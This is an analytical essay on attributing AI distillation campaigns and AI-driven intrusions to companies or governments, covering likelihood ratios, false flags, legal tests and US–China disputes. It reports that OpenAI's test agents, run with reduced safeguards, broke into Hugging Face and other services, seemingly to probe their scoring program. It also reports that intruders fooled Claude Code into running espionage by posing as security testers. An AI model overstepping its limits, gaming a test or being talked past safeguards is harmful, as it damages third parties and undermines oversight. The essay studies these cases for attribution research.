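Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding it if the laboratory is responsible divided by the probability of finding it if someone else is. The provider multiplies the odds by this ratio. In this example, the details on an account match a researcher's public profile (a ratio of 20), the queries come from an address the laboratory's staff have used before (10), and the client software has the same unusual settings as the staff's software (5). If the clues are independent, the combined ratio is 20 × 10 ×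 5 = 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 50, or 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Then the provider learns that the address and the settings both belong to a reseller that the laboratory's staff and many other customers had been using. If the laboratory had a 60% chance of using this reseller for the campaign, and another culprit had a 30% chance, the reseller's involvement has a likelihood ratio of only 2. The address and the settings add nothing further, because every request through the reseller has them. The combined ratio is now 20 × 2 = 40, and the probability is 40 / (40 + 50), or about 44%.

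| Evidence considered | If all clues are independent | If two come from one reseller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 50 (2%) | 1 to 50 (2%) |
| Staff profile | 20 to 50 (29%) | 20 to 50 (29%) |
| Address added | 200 to 50 (80%) | Counted with the settings |
| Client settings added | 1,000 to 50 (95%) | 40 to 50 (44%) |

In ODNI's terms, the conclusion has gone from "almost certain" to "unlikely", even though the provider still has all its logs. The probability also depends on how many other organisations had the money and motive for such a campaign. If only ten did, the final probability in the reseller case would be 80%. If 500 did, even three independent clues would give only 67%.

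Rid and Buchanan warn that abstraction can hide a lack of insight, and that even the mathematical notation in the Diamond Model may suggest more precision than analysts have. Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave the model's confidence values undefined so that each organisation can decide what they mean.

The objection is sound, because nobody has measured how often an innocent account matches a laboratory's staff, and the ratio of 20 is a guess. A company that published "95%" on this basis would mislead its readers. The calculation still helps investigators decide what to find out next. Here, learning who else used the reseller would help more than a third clue from the same reseller.

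### False flags

The calculation also assumes that nobody planted the clues. A false flag is evidence an attacker leaves to make someone else look responsible. The best-known example in computer security is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Security researchers found signs pointing to North Korea, China and Russia.

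Somebody copied the "Rich header" in Olympic Destroyer from malware made by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Many Windows programs contain a Rich header, a little-known record of the tools used to build them, and the identical headers had seemed an especially strong clue. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the header didn't fit the rest of the program. It described a compiler (a tool that turns source code into a working program) from the 1990s, but the code had come from a newer one. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included the Olympic Destroyer attack.

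A forger can copy a rare feature as easily as a common one, so the match was weaker evidence than it had looked, even though two headers would almost never be identical by chance. Kaspersky found the forgery by checking the header against another part of the file that the forger had not changed. An investigator at an endpoint can do something similar by comparing the information a client sends about itself with other systems' records.

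A clue has a lower likelihood ratio if someone could have forged it. Suppose a staff profile would turn up in 40% of campaigns that the laboratory ran and in 2% of other people's, which gives the ratio of 20 in the earlier example. If other culprits also planted such a profile in 2% of cases, the second figure would rise to 4% and the ratio would fall to 10. With the two clues from the reseller, the probability that the laboratory was responsible would fall from 44% to 29%.

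Some clues at an endpoint are much easier to fake than others.

| Clue | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A name or job title on an account | Very easy | Anyone can type it |
| Client software, language and writing style | Very easy | The sender controls them |
| Working hours | Easy | A script can keep any timetable |
| A switch to a new model on its release day | Easy | The release is public |
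| Timing that fits a published roadmap | Easy | Anyone can read the roadmap |
| A payment card in the laboratory's name | Fairly hard | The forger needs a thief or an insider |
| An address in the laboratory's own network | Hard | The forger needs a machine there to receive the replies |
| Answers from the laboratory's unreleased model | Hard | Few people outside the laboratory have access to it |

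On this scale, the traffic shift and the roadmap are weak evidence against MiniMax. The links to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's staff could belong near the top or the bottom of the table, depending on the metadata. Framing a rival with millions of queries would also be expensive, although the forger could recover some of the cost by training a model on the answers.

Easily faked clues can still be useful, because people who don't expect an investigation rarely bother to fake them. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' control system was active during Shanghai office hours and paused at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan say such patterns are easy to fake, but analysts often use them to support conclusions they have reached in other ways. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* recommends giving more weight to habits that persist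 from one campaign to the next, and assuming that some of the other signals are deliberately misleading. A distiller's method of cleaning and formatting answers might persist while its accounts and addresses change every week.

Most deception at endpoints is probably meant to hide the user rather than frame someone else, as when a broker pays a stranger to pass an identity check. But a false flag can be useful even if it doesn't fool investigators. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence services can often check other sources, so the aim may be to undermine public confidence in attribution. A company that keeps its evidence private is vulnerable to this because the public can see the planted clue but not the evidence against it.

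### Can similar answers confirm a finding?

If a laboratory trained its model on Claude's answers, the model may resemble Claude. Anyone who can use both models can look for similarities, even without access to Anthropic's logs. However, most similarities have other explanations.

A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from conversations posted online. Two models may also share phrases because their developers trained them on the same books and websites, or hired the same contractors to write examples. Even when a model has clearly learned from Claude's answers, its developer may have bought them from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or used another model that had learned from Claude.

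A better test would compare the questions in the suspected campaign with similar questions that nobody sent. Suppose the provider takes 1,000 questions from each group that Claude answers with an unusual mistake. If the suspect model repeats Claude's mistake on 90 questions from the campaign and 12 of the others, a general resemblance to Claude can't easily explain the difference. The provider would need to check that the two groups were equally difficult and that the questions had not appeared elsewhere online. It would also have to give the questions to an independent laboratory, and doing so might expose innocent customers if some of the accounts were shared.

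Planted answers would be stronger evidence. A provider could choose 20 obscure questions that each have two equally good answers, and toss a coin for each question to decide which answer the suspect accounts receive. A model that had never seen these answers would be expected to prefer the chosen one about ten times. If each choice is independent, it would have about a 0.13% chance of agreeing 17 or more times, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing all 20 times. Because the coin tosses are random, a shared preference for one of the answers could not explain such a high score. Even a perfect score would show only that the developer had trained on the answers, which a reseller could have collected first.

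Some forms of copying might leave little resemblance between the two models. When DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers, Claude influenced which answers the new model preferred, but the model did not have to learn Claude's wording. If the accounts submitted answers from an unreleased model for grading, the provider's logs would contain samples of that model's writing. Once the laboratory released the model, the provider could ask it the same questions and compare its answers with those in the logs. A close match would be hard to forge in advance and would point to someone with early access to the model. However, the developer might change the model a great deal before release, so a poor match would not clear the laboratory.

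### Disputes over unpublished evidence

Anthropic said it was publishing its account "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the account includes no addresses, dates of traffic or names of staff, so outsiders can judge only whether the reasoning makes sense.

Anthropic also has an interest in whom the campaigns are attributed to. It competes with the laboratories it accused, and in the same statement it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. ODNI's standards forbid analysts from shaping an assessment to support a policy, but they don't apply to companies. A company with an interest can still be right, but readers have less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. The argument for chip restrictions also needs separate evidence, because proving who ran the campaigns would not show that the restrictions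 work.

The Congressional Research Service ranks sources of attribution by authority. Court findings come first, followed by indictments and official statements, then research by private organisations such as security companies. Victims' claims are in the lowest group, conjecture, because victims rarely provide evidence or analysis. Anthropic falls somewhere between private research and conjecture, since it was the victim but also did the analysis. The ranking needs some caution here, because a victim with the complete logs may know more than a security company that sees only part of the traffic.

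Providers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Once a provider publishes an address or the setting that exposed an account, operators can change it. Researchers at Kaspersky told Rid and Buchanan that the operators of a spying campaign called Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Publishing logs could also expose customers, because a relay may mix a distiller's requests with those of a law firm or a hospital. And if Anthropic named the wrong individual researchers, it could do them serious harm.

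Rid and Buchanan nevertheless argue for more openness. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets other analysts improve on it and helps other possible victims defend themselves. It can also disrupt the attackers. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese hacking group in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160 days. Exposure can also produce new evidence, because attackers may make mistakes while shutting down in a hurry.

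Governments often publish little as well. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers was unusually specific about the victims and the stolen files, but gave few forensic details. Mandiant had published more about the same unit 15 months earlier. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, found that governments mention evidence or say how probable their conclusion is in only some official attributions. Eichensehr (2020) argues that governments that publicly blame a state should provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. The argument applies, perhaps more strongly, to a company that accuses a competitor, since no court or parliament checks the company's work.

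A provider could make its claims easier to check without releasing raw logs. It could publish how many accounts matched a laboratory's staff, how many details matched for each, and when the traffic began and ended. It could let an independent auditor examine the accounts under a confidentiality agreement and report whether another explanation fits. It could also publish addresses once they are no longer in use. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. A provider could similarly report whether any accounts it had attributed later turned out to belong to someone else.

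Independent researchers have so far confirmed more about the routes used than about who is responsible. Team Cymru's scans of relays support Anthropic's description of the resale trade but could not show whether any laboratory was copying Claude.

It is also hard for an accused laboratory to prove that none of its staff ran a script. It could show an auditor records, dated before the accusation, of where a particular model's training data came from. If Anthropic privately told the laboratory which employees it had identified, the laboratory could check their work accounts and computers. Clean records would weaken the case but would not rule out a contractor. A laboratory that keeps its training data secret from competitors may also be as reluctant as Anthropic to open its records.

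## When does the evidence point to a state?

Naming a company does not settle whether a government was involved. Reports often conflate three claims: that the attacker was as capable as a state, that the attacker was based in a particular country, and that the country's government knew of the attack, encouraged it or ordered it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a criminal gang can work from Shanghai without any official knowing, and a government can hire a contractor of modest skill who lives abroad.

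Press coverage of the American accusations against China shows how a claim about location turns into a claim about the government. In April 2026, a White House memorandum blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Axios reported an accusation against "China-backed actors", which implies that the state supported them. When NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies in September, Defense One blamed the whole country in its headline, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies had written that distillation was at the core of the companies' own model development, but CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described it as a critical part of China's industrial policy.

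### How capable was the attacker?

A state-level actor is a government body, or a group that a government directs or equips, with more resources than ordinary criminals or firms. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, ranks operations in five tiers according to these resources.

| Tier | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
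| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
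| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The top two tiers also assume help that only a government can give, such as legal cover or the ability to intercept communications.

RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights, which normally requires a break-in, whereas copying a model through its endpoint mostly takes accounts and money. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had cost three cents, the campaign would have cost about $4.5 million. That is a tier 4 budget, but one of China's largest companies could pay it without state help. For endpoint attacks, a more useful test is therefore whether the attacker needed something only a government could supply. The distillation campaigns described so far did not obviously need any such thing.

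An unusual technique can also make an attacker look more skilled than he is. HONESTCUE, the malware that requested code from Gemini, left no trace of that code on the disk. But Google Threat Intelligence Group suspected one person or a small group with modest expertise, partly because delivery was tested on the chat service Discord and a single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware.

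### What did the government do?

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), written for the Atlantic Council think tank, sets out ten degrees of state responsibility. Healey thought analysts spent too much effort finding the attacking machine and too little deciding which government to hold responsible.

| Degree | The government's part in the attack |
|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | It helps to stop the attack |
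| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | It cooperates but cannot stop the attack |
| 3. State-ignored | It knows about the attack but is unwilling to act |
| 4. State-encouraged | It encourages the attackers as a matter of policy, but they stay in control |
| 5. State-shaped | It gives the attackers some support |
| 6. State-coordinated | It coordinates them, for example by suggesting details of the operation |
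| 7. State-ordered | It directs others to attack on its behalf |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Part of its own cyber forces attacks without permission |
| 9. State-executed | It attacks with its own forces |
| 10. State-integrated | It combines its own forces with outside attackers |

One group can move between these degrees from week to week. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They alleged that the company sometimes broke into e-mail accounts at the request of China's security ministries, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the ministries what it stole. On Healey's spectrum, the first kind of job is state-ordered, while the second is closer to state-encouraged. The victim's logs might look identical in both cases, and an investigator would need evidence from inside i-Soon or the ministries to tell them apart.

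### The legal test

International law sets a single threshold for state responsibility, rather than Healey's ten degrees. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice has read "control" strictly. In 1986, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and had helped select their targets. The court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. In 1999, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised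 armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its own test in 2007.

On either reading, the law does not attribute a distillation campaign to a government that only knew about it or encouraged it in general terms. Owning part of the company is not control of a particular operation, so the state fund's one-fifth stake in the invented accounting case would not meet the test. Healey's state-ordered, state-executed and state-integrated attacks would meet it, as would most rogue attacks, since a state answers for its own agencies even when they exceed their orders. State-shaped and state-coordinated attacks are the hard cases, because attribution depends on how much support the government gave and how closely it managed the work.

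A state's knowledge of an attack can also matter legally. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. An accuser would also have to show that distillation violates another state's rights, and no treaty clearly forbids collecting a chatbot's answers.

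The United States and China have a related political agreement. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. Knowingly supporting a theft requires more than knowing about it, and China does not accept that distillation is theft.

### The usual signs of a state

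Analysts often infer that a state is involved from the characteristics of a campaign. A characteristic is useful evidence only if it is more common in state campaigns than in those of rich companies and large criminal groups. Many of the signs analysts usually rely on don't meet this test when the target is an inference endpoint.

An attack's scale and cost can rule out a student or a lone hacker, but not an AI laboratory, which may spend far more on computing than on queries. They don't help when the attacker uses stolen keys, because the victims pay.

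Persistence is slightly better evidence. Criminals tend to give up on a target that brings in no money, so years of work against an unprofitable one may suggest an intelligence service. But a company that wants fresh training data for every new model also has a reason to keep coming back. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-based group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and prepare intrusions, but many honest programmers use AI models just as often.

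Attacks that keep regular office hours suggest salaried staff, but companies employ salaried staff too. The hours don't identify a country either, since Beijing shares its time with Singapore, Taipei and Perth. A pause during China's national holiday in early October would make mainland China more likely than Perth, but it wouldn't distinguish a ministry from a start-up. Automation makes the timing weaker evidence still, because software can send requests all night and only the moments when a person intervenes reflect working hours.

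Language is a less useful clue to an attacker's origin than it used to be. Investigators looked for poor grammar or awkward phrasing, but Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers can largely remove such clues with a language model. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages. In a distillation campaign, attackers may choose the language of the prompts only because the new model is supposed to answer in it.

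The choice of targets can be much stronger evidence if few private buyers would want the information. Temp.HEX, another China-based group, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about particular people, including some in Pakistan, and about separatist organisations in several countries. A government is the most obvious customer for that research. By contrast, every AI laboratory wants better coding and reasoning, so a campaign to copy those skills from Claude fits a company at least as well as a state.

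Even targets that suggest a state may not be enough to attribute an attack to one. An actor that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and e-mail addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Google's analysts left the actor unattributed, even though the campaign's focus on Ukraine and the defence sector looks like wartime espionage.

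Overlap with a known state group is usually the strongest sign of state involvement, because it connects the new case to years of earlier research. Any errors in that research also carry over to the new case. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a known group works for a government and 80% sure that the same group ran a new campaign. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is only 64%.

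Whether an attack seems motivated by profit is weak evidence of whether a state is behind it. North Korea's state hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund their government, and in February 2025 the FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. i-Soon was a business even when it worked for a ministry. A distiller earns nothing until its new model attracts customers, so its campaign looks unprofitable in the provider's logs.

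### The Hugging Face breach and capability

A case from July 2026 shows how misleading an attacker's capability can be as evidence of a state. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived computing environments that carried out many thousands of actions. The intruder collected credentials, moved through several internal clusters and kept shifting its control channel, which was hosted on public services. The company recorded more than 17,000 events and had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

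Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacker had done but knew little about who the attacker was. The software seemed to build on a framework for security research, which many people could have used. The company did not know which model ran the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and named no suspect.

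The investigation produced traffic that looked hostile. When Hugging Face sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead ran the analysis on its own computers using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The attackers in the Hugging Face incident turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which covers the findings published by OpenAI and two outside organisations, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents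 took part.

OpenAI identified the source by matching credentials. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI named its own agents as the source on 21 July, after taking about a week to notice what they had done. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that OpenAI later found they had broken into other services too. The match depended on records from both companies, and Hugging Face might never have traced the attack to OpenAI from its own logs alone. An admission from the source is also much stronger evidence than any resemblance an outside analyst could have found.

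Without that admission, the attack would have fitted a common picture of state espionage. It was large and well coordinated, it used decoys, its targets included internal data and credentials, and it had no obvious profit motive. METR, one of the outside organisations, concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, a motive few analysts would have considered.

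RAND's tiers measure an operation partly by how many people it takes. The attack lasted about three days, so an analyst who mistook each of the 700 agents for a person would have counted about 2,100 days of work. Ten people working for four months, a typical tier 3 operation, would put in only about 800 days. The analyst might then have looked for a team that only a state or a very large criminal group could assemble.

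A calculation with invented figures shows how agents can weaken the inference from large-scale coordination to a state. Suppose that 30% of state intrusions show coordination on the scale of hundreds of operators, compared with 1% of other intrusions. Finding such coordination then multiplies the odds of a state by 30. If the odds were 1 to 4 beforehand, the probability of a state rises from 20% to 88%. If cheap agents raise the share among other intrusions to 10%, the odds only triple, and the probability rises to 43%. States can use agents too, but even if all state intrusions showed this coordination, the odds would grow only tenfold, and the probability would be 71%.

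Capability still has some value as evidence despite the breach. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies, and it was using an unreleased model, so an analyst who concluded that the attacker had unusual resources would have been right. But the analyst would have been wrong to assume that only governments have such resources, or that somebody must have ordered the attack.

### A state-sponsored group that used Claude

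In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on intruders who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 other organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the intruders got into a handful of them. They had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and assessed "with high confidence" that it was Chinese and state-sponsored.

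The group's technical capability does not explain that judgement. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group mostly used open-source security testing tools and developed little of its own. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work. A competent criminal group could probably have bought the same access and downloaded the same tools.

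The published report gives almost no reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some in an interview with CyberScoop that month. He cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored activity, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to pause for a Chinese holiday.

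The overlaps are the most important evidence, but outsiders cannot judge them without knowing whether they involved, say, a private server or a popular proxy service. The list of targets helps somewhat, because government agencies interest spies more than they interest most companies, though an industrial rival might also want a chemical manufacturer's secrets. The hours and the holiday support the claim about location but add little to the claim about the government.

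Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other organisations can look for in their own logs. One of them, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, also thought that existing defences would probably detect open-source tools anyway. Indicators would have helped possible victims and let other companies test the overlap with known Chinese groups.

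A day after publishing the announcement, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It corrected nothing else and added nothing about the attribution. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so they may have received indicators privately. That would help the victims but would not let independent researchers check who was responsible.

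"State-sponsored" is also vague. It could describe a contractor that received some support, a company acting on orders or a unit of the security ministry, almost anything from the fifth to the tenth degree on Healey's spectrum. However confident Anthropic was in the label, readers cannot tell from it which of these Anthropic meant, and the legal consequences would differ.

GTG-1002 used a model to attack third parties, so the case does not contradict Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding that no state group it tracked attacked a frontier model directly in 2025. The group attributed copying to private companies and researchers. Its finding is good evidence that copying was mainly commercial in 2025, but it covers only the groups that Google tracks and not the campaigns of 2026. It also cannot rule out a government customer, because if an intelligence service had obtained Gemini's answers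 through a private company, Google would probably have seen only the company in its logs.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

In the joint advisory of September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI write that the six companies extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", and later that China's AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". These statements differ slightly, because an official could know that laboratories in general relied on answers from American models without knowing that MiniMax, for example, was collecting them.

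If the agencies used ODNI's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%. Neither passage gives a confidence level or explains how the agencies know. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* contrasts this cautious wording with the technical detail in the rest of the advisory.

On Healey's spectrum, the claim comes closest to state-ignored, the third degree. But that degree also requires the government to be unwilling to act, which awareness alone does not show. Talks in Chengdu in July 2026, where American officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation, provide some evidence of unwillingness. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation in Khaleej Times, reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual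 property, but made no concrete commitments.

The talks also show that any claim of "awareness" needs a date. Chinese regulators certainly knew of the American allegations by July 2026, since Anthropic had made them public in February. That does not show that they already knew about DeepSeek's queries in late 2024, when the advisory says the campaigns began.

CyberScoop goes slightly further, describing the practice in its own words, not the agencies', as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed support only part of this description. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package that includes guidance on distillation for industry, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that need less computing power. None of the government documents instructs companies to distil American models. A factory could follow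 the policy by shrinking a Chinese model to run on its own machines, without sending any requests to Claude.

There is good evidence that the state encourages distillation, but little evidence that it encourages fake accounts. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training. Companies acting on orders would have less need to ask, although the report of these questions comes from one unnamed person.

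The two statements about awareness would not meet the legal test, because neither alleges state instructions, direction or control. The American government may not need to meet that test, because sanctions and export restrictions on a company require evidence against the company, not the Chinese government. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft.

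### Dates that do not fit

Other models besides GPT-5 have release dates that conflict with the advisory. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The table gives the release dates of R1, V3 and six of the twelve American models.

| Model | Release date |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 |
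| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

Early August might loosely count as the middle of the year, but the end of September does not. At least eight of the twelve models came out after the original R1, including both versions of Gemini 2.5 on the list, so they cannot have helped to train it.

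A fairly innocent explanation is that the agencies meant the whole V3 family and gave too early an end date. DeepSeek kept updating its models and released V3.2 in December 2025. In that case, every model on the list could have contributed to some version of V3. The advisory does not say this, and its claim about R1 would still need correcting for most of the list.

The list of 18 models for Moonshot has problems too. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, the popular name for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot could have trained on that model's answers without any OpenAI account, fraudulent or not. Perhaps the agencies copied labels from several sources without reconciling them.

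Because of these mistakes, an investigator should not use the advisory to establish which model a company copied in which month. The mistakes are also a reason to trust the claim about the government's awareness a little less, since readers can't check that claim themselves. But they don't show that the campaigns never happened, and providers had already reported several of the campaigns.

### China's replies

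Chinese officials rejected the accusations each time. In April 2026, the embassy in Washington called the White House memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, an embassy spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which also reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to the Associated Press article *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

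The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest answer in a statement on 9 September. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* translates it in full. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' interests and of endorsing user agreements that unfairly exclude whole regions. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

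A government would probably deny such a charge whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. The omissions are more interesting. The statement defends distillation in general but does not address the transfer stations or shared subscriptions in the advisory, or the claim that the government was aware. It also does not adopt the six companies' conduct as China's own. Doing so could have made the state responsible after the fact under the 2001 articles.

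The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese developers publish their models for others to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms do not. The ministry has a stronger case in objecting that American security agencies have taken up the complaints of private companies, because some of the evidence behind the advisory may come from those companies.

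The dispute had moved on to sanctions by the end of the year. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson objected to US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investment firms, and said the accusations of trade-secret theft that led to them had no basis in fact.
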